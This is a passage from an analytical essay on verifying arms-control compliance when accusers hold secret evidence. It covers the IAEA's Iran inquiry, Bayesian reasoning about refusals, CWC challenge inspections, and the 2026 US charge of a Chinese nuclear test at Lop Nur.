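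Iran saw part of the collection, and in May 2008 it replied in more than a hundred pages, calling the documents forgeries. They were electronic files, which anyone could have altered, and Iran pointed out that they lacked the markings it would expect on secret papers. This was a fair objection, since Iran could not examine the originals and the IAEA had exposed forged documents about Iraqi uranium only five years earlier. But Iran accepted that some of the names and events were real, and said the work was for civilian purposes or conventional weapons.

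This admission gave the two sides something to discuss, whether or not the documents were genuine. If an engineer had tested a certain kind of detonator, Iran could explain why without first seeing the original document that mentioned him. Instead, according to the agency, Iran stopped discussing the substance of the allegations in August 2008 and kept demanding the documents.

The agency came to rely less on the laptop material. By November 2011 it had information from more than ten governments and from its own interviews and inquiries. It judged the information credible overall and published a long annex describing the suspected work. It also asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military site near Tehran where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives. Iran refused, and it spent the three years after the agency named the site altering it. From February 2012, satellite pictures showed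 Iran changing the building and moving large amounts of earth.

In July 2015 Iran signed a nuclear agreement with six powers, and relief from sanctions then depended on finishing the investigation. Iran gave the agency written explanations in August, although they had never settled their argument about the documents. Amano entered the building at Parchin in September and found it empty. In its final assessment, dated 2 December 2015, the agency said that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined its ability to check what had happened there.

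The assessment concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and some less coordinated ones afterwards. These had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and the IAEA had no credible sign of any after 2009. The assessment also found that the green salt design was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. So the accusers were right about the main point, but at least one part of the collection was much less impressive than it first looked. The IAEA's Board closed the matter two weeks later, and governments that wanted the nuclear agreement to go ahead had good reason not to press for more.

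Iran was right that it could not properly test copies of documents whose originals it had not seen, but it had also done much of what the documents described.

### What a reply reveals

People often treat an evasive reply as a sign of guilt. The more often innocent governments would reply the same way, the weaker that sign is.

Suppose an accuser has had 100 suspicions of similar quality, and 30 of them were justified. When it raises another, it should put the chance of guilt at 30% before it hears a reply. Now suppose that 90% of guilty governments demand evidence before they will talk, but so do 80% of innocent ones. Out of 100 accused governments, 27 guilty and 56 innocent ones would make the demand. A government that makes it therefore has a 27 in 83 chance of being guilty, or about 33%, which is barely higher than the accuser's original estimate.

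The accuser learns more if the accused government refuses a visit. Suppose 30 of 100 accused governments are guilty, and 80% of the guilty ones and 40% of the innocent ones refuse. Then 24 guilty and 28 innocent governments refuse, so the chance of guilt after a refusal is about 46%. The accuser should be more worried than before, but the accused is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

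| What the accused does | Guilty governments that do it | Innocent governments that do it | Chance of guilt afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demands evidence before talking | 27 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 33% |
| Refuses a visit | 24 of 30 | 28 of 70 | 46% |
| Refuses a visit after hearing which building and why | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 77% |

An accuser who makes a more specific request gets a more informative reply, as the last row shows. The figures are all invented, but this point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An innocent government may refuse a vague request to look around a military site because it has many secrets there. Most innocent governments would have less reason to refuse if the accuser named one building and offered to look only for certain equipment. If only 10% of innocent governments still refused, and guilty ones behaved as before, a refusal would raise the chance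 of guilt to about 77%.

The formal version is Bayes' rule. The odds of guilt after a reply equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of guilty governments that give that reply divided by the share of innocent ones that do. For the demand for evidence, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1, which hardly changes the odds. It is 2 for the refusal of a vague visit and 8 for the refusal of a specific one.

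It is hard to estimate how likely an innocent government is to behave suspiciously. Before 2003, American analysts saw Iraq obstruct inspectors and fail to account for its old weapons, and assumed that only a government with weapons would behave like that. Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret without keeping proper records. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still be dangerous, a motive for looking guilty that his accusers had not taken seriously.

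DeSutter proposed a different test to Congress in 2019. She said that a government that has violated an agreement by mistake will correct the violation once somebody points it out, so a refusal very probably means the violation was deliberate. This is sensible when both sides agree on what happened, but it fails if the accused denies the facts, because a government that believes its missile is legal will also refuse to destroy it. Russia turned out to be guilty, but the test would have condemned it even if it had been innocent.

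Guilty governments can also learn which replies look bad. If accusers treat every refusal as a confession, a guilty government will agree to a visit and clean up the site first, as the Soviets did before the 1991 visits to their biological institutes. Agreeing to a visit would then reassure the accuser less.

### Starting without full evidence

Because a demand for evidence is so uninformative, both sides do better if they can move beyond it. The accuser could begin by naming a place, a period, the type of activity, and the rule it may have broken. For the Russian missile, these might have been Kapustin Yar, the years from 2008, flights of a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, and the treaty article that banned them. An honest official could take these details to the test range and ask for the records. They would not include the range data, the photographs, or anything about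 how the Americans knew.

Even this minimum puts the source at some risk, because naming the type of activity narrows the search for it. The accuser can reduce that risk by giving a longer period or a broader description of the activity, and sometimes it will have to wait. But if it won't give even these four things, it can't fairly complain that the accused hasn't answered. If it does give them and the accused still says it has no idea what the charge is about, that reply is worth taking seriously as a sign of guilt, because few innocent governments would give it.

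The accused can also engage without admitting anything. DeSutter told Congress that earlier in the INF Treaty's history, Moscow had often changed what it was doing and returned to compliance without ever saying it had broken the treaty. The dispute over Soviet air-defence radar in the 1970s ended the same way. This only works if the accuser lets the other side comply without a confession. The War Zone reports that some experts thought Russia was keeping silent about the 9M729 partly so that it could withdraw the missile without admitting it had existed. If they were right, naming the missile in public made that harder. The later American demand that Russia verifiably destroy every missile and launcher of the type would have amounted to a public confession. In October 2018 Ryabkov ruled out any admission, according to Interfax's *Ryabkov* (2018).

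An accuser that won't show its evidence to the accused can show it to others. Washington briefed its NATO allies on the missile for years. In July 2018 they called a violation the "most plausible assessment", and by December they had firmly concluded that Russia was in violation, according to NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The Netherlands said it had confirmed the violation independently, according to Topychkanov and colleagues. That was more persuasive than a simple endorsement, but Russia had no reason to accept a verdict from Washington's allies. When Russia put a resolution on the treaty to the UN General Assembly that December, 43 countries voted for it, 46 against, and 78 abstained. Although the countries weren't voting on the missile itself, the result suggests that the allies' agreement carried limited weight elsewhere.

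A neutral body such as the IAEA would have more standing with the accused, but the agency's experience with Iran suggests that it would need permission to show the accused enough evidence to answer properly. The states that gave the IAEA intelligence on Iran did not fully grant this. The body would also need other evidence, so that its case doesn't rest on documents that the accused can call forged.

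The accuser and the accused can also trade details for access. Neither wants to go first, because the accused may empty a building once the accuser names it, and a government that opens its buildings may be helping a spy. They could trade in small steps, with the accuser giving one more detail each time the accused allows more access. This works better if the accused also has a complaint that the accuser can answer.

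Russia complained that the missile-defence sites the United States was installing in Romania and Poland could launch missiles that the treaty banned. The sites used a launcher called the Mk 41, which American ships also used to fire cruise missiles. American officials answered that the land version lacked a major piece of hardware needed to fire such missiles. In July 2015, Acton proposed that the United States let Russians inspect the launchers and confirm that the hardware was missing. In exchange, Russia would let Americans examine the suspect missile, and would destroy the missiles under American supervision if they broke the treaty. He did not expect Russia to agree, but thought that a refusal would help Washington win the argument internationally.

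Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, made a related proposal to Congress in February 2019. The United States and Russia would give up land-based, nuclear-armed missiles of this kind and inspect each other to verify this, and Russia would be allowed to look at the sites in Romania and Poland. Other former officials and experts suggested altering the Mk 41 launcher so that it physically could not hold an offensive missile.

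Inspecting the 9M729 might have resolved much of the dispute over its range. The treaty defined range as how far the missile could fly on a full load of fuel, so experts could have estimated it by measuring the tank and engine, without flight data or knowledge of how American intelligence had tracked the missile. They would have had to choose the missile themselves from a deployed unit, since Russia might otherwise have shown them a different one under the same name. In return, Russia would have learned about the American launchers, which the United States said were harmless anyway.

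In December 2018 a Russian foreign ministry official said Moscow was ready to discuss mutual inspections. The ministry says Washington turned down its transparency proposals that winter without asking for the details. By then, American officials had decided that only destroying the missiles would be enough. The offer might have been a way to gain time, but the United States could have tested it by naming a missile unit to inspect and a date.

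## Inspections that do not depend on the accuser's proof

Washington argued with Moscow about the 9M729 missile for almost six years without any right to inspect one. An accuser that can send inspectors needs its secret evidence only to decide where they should go. Their findings can then replace the secret evidence, and other governments can examine those findings themselves.

Before the IAEA could ask for its special inspection in North Korea, it had to decide that the country's explanations were inadequate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons, gives each member government the right to an inspection without having to prove its case to anyone first.

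### Asking for clarification

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, members should, whenever possible, first try to clear up a doubt among themselves. A government that receives a clarification request must answer as soon as possible, and within ten days. It must give enough information to settle the doubt and explain how the information settles it. The accuser has to say what worries it, but the treaty doesn't require it to show its evidence.

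The accuser can also send its question through the Executive Council, a group of 41 member governments that oversees the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's Director-General forwards the question within 24 hours, and the accused again has ten days to answer. If the accuser finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council may have a group of experts examine the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the convention's members. The Council must tell every member of the convention about the request, so a government that wants to keep its suspicion quiet would do better to write directly to the accused.

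Britain and Russia argued over these rules in March 2018, after a nerve agent nearly killed the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. On 12 March, eight days after the attack, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that the poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Russia had developed. She considered it highly likely that Russia was responsible, because of its capability and its record of assassinations, according to the British foreign ministry's *Update on UK response to the Salisbury Incident* (2018). According to the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, Britain wanted Russia to explain by the end of 13 March whether it had carried out the attack or lost control of the agent, and to disclose the whole Novichok programme to the OPCW.

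The Russian ambassador to the OPCW called the accusations unfounded (Shulgin, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). Russia wanted a sample of the substance and a formal request under Article IX, which would have given it ten days to answer. It rejected any dialogue "based on a language of ultimatums" in its *Response to the Statement by the European Union*. Britain replied that Article IX did not stop the victim of a chemical attack from seeking a quick answer (UK government, *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 87th Executive Council session*).

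Both governments had a point. Nothing in Article IX prevents an accuser from asking for a reply within a day, but the accused doesn't break the convention by missing a deadline that the accuser chose. The article doesn't prescribe a form for direct requests either, so Britain had arguably made one when it summoned the Russian ambassador. In that case Russia's ten days ran out on 22 March. In early April, more than three weeks after the request, Britain was still complaining that it had received no substantive response, so lack of time doesn't explain Russia's silence. But if Britain had allowed the full ten days from the start, it would have waited nine days longer and Russia would have had one less ground for complaint.

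The demand for a sample is harder to judge. Russia could have used one to compare with whatever its own laboratories had kept if it was innocent, or to learn how much of the agent Britain had recovered, and in what condition, if it was guilty. Article IX does not oblige an accuser to hand over samples when it asks for clarification, and Britain instead invited the OPCW to take its own. OPCW experts met British defence scientists and police on 19 March, and obtained environmental and medical samples to send to designated laboratories, according to the UK government's *Statement from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW regularly tests the competence of these laboratories.

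The OPCW presented its report on 11 April and, at Britain's request, shared it with all members. The UK government's *OPCW Executive Council meeting* records that the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the agent. Other governments no longer had to rely on a British laboratory to identify the poison. But the analysis did not establish who had made or used it, so the case against Russia still rested on intelligence and inference. An inspection in Russia might have helped, but Britain would have needed to know which laboratory to name.

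### Demanding an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member government can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not, without asking for clarification first. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists what the request must contain: the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, a description of the suspected violation, the rule concerned, and "all appropriate information" behind the accuser's concern.

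This last requirement is awkward for an accuser with a secret source, because the accused also receives the request. But the convention sets no standard of proof and doesn't define "appropriate". The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and helps the accuser fill it in if necessary, but doesn't decide whether the accusation is convincing. An accuser could probably describe its suspicion in a few sentences and attach a commercial satellite picture. If it wrote much less than that, other governments might think the request was frivolous.

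The Executive Council then has 12 hours in which it can stop the inspection. Stopping it requires three quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it, including any who abstain or are undecided. An accuser with a few firm allies therefore doesn't need to show its evidence to the other members.

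If the Council doesn't act, the inspection follows a timetable:

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country | The accused learns which site they want to see |
| Within 12 hours of their arrival | The accused starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours | The accused brings the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours | The accused lets them in |

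The accuser can submit its request without the exact location and add the location shortly before the accused has to receive it. None of the inspectors may come from the accuser's country or the accused's. The accuser may propose an observer. The accused can refuse the observer, but the inspectors must mention the refusal in their report.

Once the inspectors are inside, managed access applies. The accused must allow as much access as it can, but its staff can take papers out of offices, cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. They can limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals or their breakdown products, which keeps inspectors from learning the recipe for a new drug. They can also limit inspectors to a set number of buildings, though the inspectors choose which ones. This limit matters little to inspectors with a good tip, because they need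 to see only one building, but inspectors without a tip need luck to choose the right one.

If the accused keeps a room closed, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room is irrelevant. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors report what they found and how much access and cooperation they received, and the report goes to every member. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must examine whether the accuser should pay some of the cost.

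### Why nobody had asked for one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There were many accusations in that period. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had never asked for an inspection there. In April 2018 an American-led coalition bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, who asked why Washington didn't send inspectors if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

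A government planning an air strike has the same reasons to keep quiet as Israel had in 2007. But after the bombing of Syria's chemical weapons sites, the US Defense Department acknowledged that Syria probably still had some ability to carry out chemical attacks. Inspectors might have found out more about what remained than the bombing revealed.

The OPCW explains the record partly by changed circumstances. Governments designed challenge inspections for a different security and political environment, and have since preferred to request missions suited to the case, as in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* likewise describes governments as hesitant to use challenge inspections and more willing to rely on ad hoc investigations under the Director-General's general authority. This explains the cases in which somebody has already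 used a chemical weapon well, since investigators can begin with the victims, but it doesn't explain why no government has asked to see a suspected secret factory.

The political risk to the accuser probably explains more of the disuse. As UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, a request amounts to an accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, every member will read that in their report. An accuser that is fairly sure of its source but not certain may prefer to keep its suspicion to itself. The long disuse adds to the risk, because the first government to request an inspection would seem to be doing something extreme.

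Missing information could also seriously delay an inspection that is supposed to begin at 12 hours' notice. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, 107 had provided no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use, and about a tenth had not given usable information about visas. These gaps are easy to fix, so leaving them open suggests that many governments don't expect such an inspection.

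In the latest case, the United States accused the Sudanese army in May 2025 of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war. In July, Sudan asked for the information behind the accusation (Sudan Tribune, *Sudan asks U.S. for evidence on chemical weapons claim*, 2025). By then Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent requests under Article IX and Sudan had responded, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Governments without much intelligence of their own can ask for clarification because they don't have to present evidence.

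A Sudanese committee reported in July 2026 that it had found nothing to support the charge at the sites it examined. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, describes the exchange that followed. The American ambassador said that a domestic inquiry could not replace independent verification, and called on Sudan to give the OPCW unhindered access. Sudan said it had already offered to receive American experts and Washington had not responded.

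The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reports that former OPCW officials and inspectors had seen pictures of what looked like gas canisters converted into bombs. One of them, Gareth Williams, said the OPCW could act only if member governments gave it a mandate. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that in November the clarification process was still under way, and that the OPCW's head said governments had not shared detailed information and invited them to do so in confidence.

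The United States could request the access it has been calling for, but it would have to name a site in a country at war. The inspectors would also need to find more than chlorine, which Sudan could say it uses to treat water. Converted canisters would be much harder to explain. Sudan should have little reason to object to neutral inspectors if its offer was sincere.

### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also provides for inspections on request, but it is not in force because some of the required countries have not ratified it. Until it takes effect, any visits to Chinese or American test sites would need a separate agreement.

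The treaty requires an inspection request to rest on data from its own network of monitoring stations, on technical information from a government's national technical means, or on both. The government must have collected its information in line with international law. An informant's report would not qualify, although it could help the accuser decide which faint tremor to study more closely.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
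| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for a request | "All appropriate information" | Data from monitoring stations or national technical means |
| Votes | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | Goes ahead only if 30 of 51 Council members vote for it |
| Time for the Council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Area | A site with a specified perimeter | Up to 1,000 square kilometres |

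Under the test-ban treaty, 22 Council members could prevent an inspection by opposing it, abstaining or staying away. The accuser would have four days to persuade 30 governments, most of which it may not trust with its best intelligence, so it would again have to choose between revealing its sources and risking the vote. The negotiators had some reason to demand more here, because an underground explosion shakes the ground and many countries can examine the seismic data, while a secret chemical plant may give outsiders nothing to measure. The inspectors could also search a much larger area. But an accuser would most need an inspection after a very small test, which produces the weakest seismic evidence.

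### Hiding a tip among routine visits

An inspection can still endanger the source if the accused wonders why the inspectors chose that site. Regular visits can reduce this danger if the accuser gives no reasons for them.

Suppose a country has 100 sites and runs a secret weapons programme at one of them. It thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has told its rival about the programme. The rival may visit ten sites a year without explaining its choices, and this year it visits the secret site. How worried should the country be about a leak?

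The answer depends on how the rival chooses sites. Assume that a rival with a tip always visits the secret site, and one without a tip picks its ten sites at random. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have a tip and visit the secret site. Of the other 950, a tenth, or 95, would visit it by chance. So 50 of the 145 visits would result from a leak, and the country should raise its estimate of a leak from 5% to about 34%. If each rival could visit only one site a year, an average of only 9.5 of the 950 would visit the secret site by chance, and the estimate would rise to about 84%.

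| Visits allowed each year | Chance of reaching the secret site by luck | Estimated chance of a leak after a visit there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% |
| 20 | 20% | 21% |
| 50 | 50% | 10% |

For this to work, the rival has to make all its visits every year, even when it suspects nothing. If it visited only when it had a tip, any visit would reveal the leak. It should also be careful about returning to the same site. A rival without a tip would pick the same site two years running only 1% of the time, so if a rival with a tip always returned, a second visit would raise the estimate to 84%, even with ten visits a year.

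A rival with a tip could protect its source further by tossing a coin to decide whether to visit the secret site in the first year. A visit there would then raise the estimate to only about 21%, the same as if the rival had twice as many visits. But half the time, the weapons programme would continue for another year.

Real inspectors would favour suspicious sites over random ones. Suppose that a rival without a tip makes its ten visits among the 20 sites that look most suspicious in satellite pictures. If the secret site is one of the 20, the rival has an even chance of visiting it anyway, and a visit raises the estimated chance that somebody has talked to only about 10%. If the secret site looks like a dairy, a visit almost certainly means that somebody has talked. Tips are most useful for finding sites like the dairy, where a visit does least to hide the tip.

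Even then, the country has learned only that its rival probably knows about the site, which may leave thousands of possible sources. The inspectors should look at several buildings there so that they don't accidentally help the country narrow its search for the source.

Challenge inspections do little to hide that a request is based on a tip. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must refrain from unfounded requests, so an accuser can't disguise a real request by making arbitrary ones as well. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia a quota of 18 inspections a year each, but only at declared sites, and a government is unlikely to declare a secret site. A quota could hide a tip about an undeclared site only if it also covered undeclared places, and governments with many lawful secrets would be reluctant to agree to that.

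### Moved evidence, refusals and abuse

Under the chemical weapons rules, a guilty government can have a full day after learning which site the inspectors want to see before it must record the vehicles leaving it, and five days before it must let the inspectors in. The inspectors may check lorries on their way out, subject to managed access, but not people or private cars, so an official could take records away by car. A production line is harder to remove, and chemical traces may survive a hurried cleaning. The inspectors can take air, soil and waste-water samples outside the perimeter as soon as they reach it.

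Years of access don't guarantee success either. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Syria had declared. In its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the OPCW said Syria's former authorities had continuously tried to mislead it. President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions he had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The new government has also handed over more than 100,000 documents.

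A government can also keep the inspectors out. Members of the convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but the OPCW cannot force its way in. The members would have to decide on a punishment, as the UN Security Council had to with North Korea. The accuser could still cite the refusal as evidence of guilt without exposing a source.

Managed access only partly protects unrelated secrets. Inspectors learn something from a site's layout and from what its staff cover up. Companies may object even when their government has nothing to hide, as Pfizer did in the 1990s. In the example of the 100 sites, at least nine of the ten visits each year would go to places with no weapons programme. The quota protects the accuser's source, but raising it would therefore expose more of the accused's lawful secrets.

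An accuser might request inspections repeatedly to disrupt a rival's factories or study its industry. The chemical weapons rules discourage this by letting the Council block abusive requests and consider charging the accuser for them. A fixed quota sets a firmer limit, since the accused knows in advance how many visits it must accept. Inspections also cost money, and in October 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organization was running out of funds because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time, and that it might have to cut back its core work.

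## Private talks and public accusation: the suspected Chinese nuclear tests

Nobody can demand an inspection of China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang, because the test-ban treaty is not in force. The United States therefore had to rely on persuasion when it accused China of a secret test there. It made the charge publicly in February 2026, and the first reported private talks about it came afterwards.

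### The accusation

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, spoke at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed negotiating body in Geneva. According to the text in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), he said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was roughly 15,000 tons. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

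Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls the February speech the first direct accusation. Liang notes that a State Department report of August 2019 said China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not conclude that China had broken its commitments.

DiNanno gave a date but no time, place or data. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at a Washington think tank that a seismic station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT from Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. Six days later he told the Conference on Disarmament that the signals indicated a single explosion and did not look like mining, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

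Makanchi belongs to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, so citing it revealed no secret American sensor. DiNanno also said that China was preparing larger tests and that its army hid the explosions because it knew they broke a commitment. A seismometer can't show either of these things, so the claims must come from inference or from intelligence that the United States has not published. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had such intelligence.

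### What the seismic data can show

Knowing the exact time, and not just the date, was much more useful to outsiders. When only the date was public, the head of the CTBTO, the test-ban treaty organisation that runs the monitoring network, said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in his country's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). On 17 February, knowing the minute of the alleged test, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, which is compatible with his earlier statement.

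Floyd said that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were far smaller. Their cause could not be established with confidence from these data alone.

NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, also found a small signal from the region at 09:18. Liang reports that the signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction. Earthquakes sometimes produce it too, especially when recorded by a single station, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It also couldn't locate the source precisely.

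The location is a weak point in the American case. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA, points out that Floyd's approximate coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They also put the two events nearly 60 kilometres apart. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), Rombach's study for the German institute SWP, treats the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the blast. A collapse would have happened in the same place as the explosion, so the distance counts against his explanation. It doesn't disprove it, because estimated locations for such faint signals can be badly wrong, but Rombach is too confident when he says that this is precisely what happened.

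Rombach puts the network's threshold for reliable detection at 500 to 1,000 tons. The network can pick up much smaller explosions in some places, particularly at old test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of known tests. Liang cites a 2020 report from an American weapons laboratory that put the possible limit for such sites at a few tons. The difficulty at Lop Nur was telling what had caused the signal.

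The State Department estimates from the seismic data that the explosion was equivalent to 10 tons. If China muffled it, the real yield was larger:

| Where the explosion took place | How much the signal shrinks | Yield that would look like 10 tons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packed tightly into rock | Not at all | 10 tons |
| A long cavity, like a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
| A large cavity designed for decoupling, in rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |

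*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the chemical explosions that the factor for the long cavity comes from. Rombach uses the last row. He argues that 200 to 400 tons is too much for the experiments the treaty permits, so the explosion was probably nuclear. But that yield assumes decoupling, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without a cavity, about 10 tons of ordinary explosives could have produced the same signal, and the United States set off 16 tons underground in Nevada in 2026. The US government has not published its reasons for thinking there was a cavity.

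Small explosions are also common in the region. Kitov searched the network's data for faint events in an area slightly larger than France. He had only a date from news reports and didn't know which time zone it referred to, so he processed three days. His software found 30 events, 20 of them between 06:00 and 15:00, and he attributes most of them to open-pit mining and other industry. This doesn't explain the signal at 09:18, but a small explosion in the region on a Monday afternoon would not have been unusual.

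Rombach says that more American information would allow a better assessment, but doesn't specify what information is missing. He accepts that Washington may be withholding it to protect sources and methods. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, adds that without the full intelligence reports, nobody can rule out a misreading, for example of a conventional explosion or a permitted experiment. It is somewhat reassured that members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. This reassurance is fairly weak, because many members with similar access accepted the intelligence on Iraq in 2002.

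### China's answer

China denied the accusation. On 11 February, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "completely groundless" and a "fabrication of pretexts for its own resumption of nuclear tests". Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, said on 23 February that it was "merely a pretext for resuming its own nuclear testing". On 25 February, a reporter asked ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the accusation and mentioned the two seismic events. She called the charge "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" but did not address the events, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026).

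The complaint about a pretext has some basis. In October 2025 President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno gave the Chinese test as part of the reason for that order. Rombach notes that the American moratorium on testing allows tests if another country carries one out. Yeaw urged Beijing to "come clean" and said the United States would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage", according to a news report reposted by Jewish World Review. But the US energy secretary soon said that the American tests would not include nuclear explosions, and CNN knew of none by October 2026. Washington could also have been right about the Chinese test even if it wanted a pretext.

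By late February, China had enough detail to check its own records. It knew the place, the minute (17:18 in Beijing), the type of activity and the commitment it had supposedly broken. If a mine or a construction crew had set off the explosion, China could have said so. Its silence should raise the suspicion a little, but China is secretive about its nuclear programme in general, and it might have been running a lawful experiment that it didn't want to describe. Rombach goes too far in thinking that if Beijing doesn't respond openly, there will be strong grounds for concluding that it tested a weapon.

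### The talks

American officials planned to meet the Chinese delegation in Geneva on 24 February, the day after Yeaw's speech there. Little more became public until 24 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had been holding confidential talks with China. According to a summary of that report in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, the two sides met alongside larger gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed China to respond to the charge of low-yield testing. They also proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments, and wanted advance notice of ballistic missile launches.

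In early October CNN reported that the two governments had also discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, informally and at a preliminary stage. One source said that Chinese officials had raised the idea first. The discussions covered visits to the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the source said Washington would be open to discussing test sites too. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in September but did not discuss visits.

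Senior Chinese officials denied on 9 October that they had made such a proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right. A Chinese official may have mentioned the idea in passing without meaning it as a proposal. Former American officials told CNN that Beijing might also have suggested it to create a good atmosphere before a summit. China had reason to deny it either way, because a government accused of secret testing doesn't want to appear to offer inspections under pressure. China and Russia had both declined an invitation to the Nevada test site when Joe Biden was president.

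Officials from the United States, China and the other three nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met without publicity in New York in the week of 5 October. None of the five governments has said what the officials discussed. On 8 October, Yeaw repeated the charge against China at a public event alongside the UN General Assembly. Diplomats described his presentation as confrontational, and the Arms Control Association thought it left the prospects for talks on monitoring tests unclear.

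On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Tang's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (2026) reports that the agreement surprised observers who had doubted China would accept nuclear talks at all. By early December neither the United States nor China had announced any site visits or new sensors.

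### What each side could offer

Several seismic stations closer to Lop Nur would deal with the main weakness in the evidence, because they would pick up fainter signals than Makanchi can and together could locate an explosion much more precisely. Yeaw says China has refused to allow stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. Stations near Lop Nur would reveal the timing and size of China's lawful explosions, but that is a modest secret to give up if China learns the same about Nevada.

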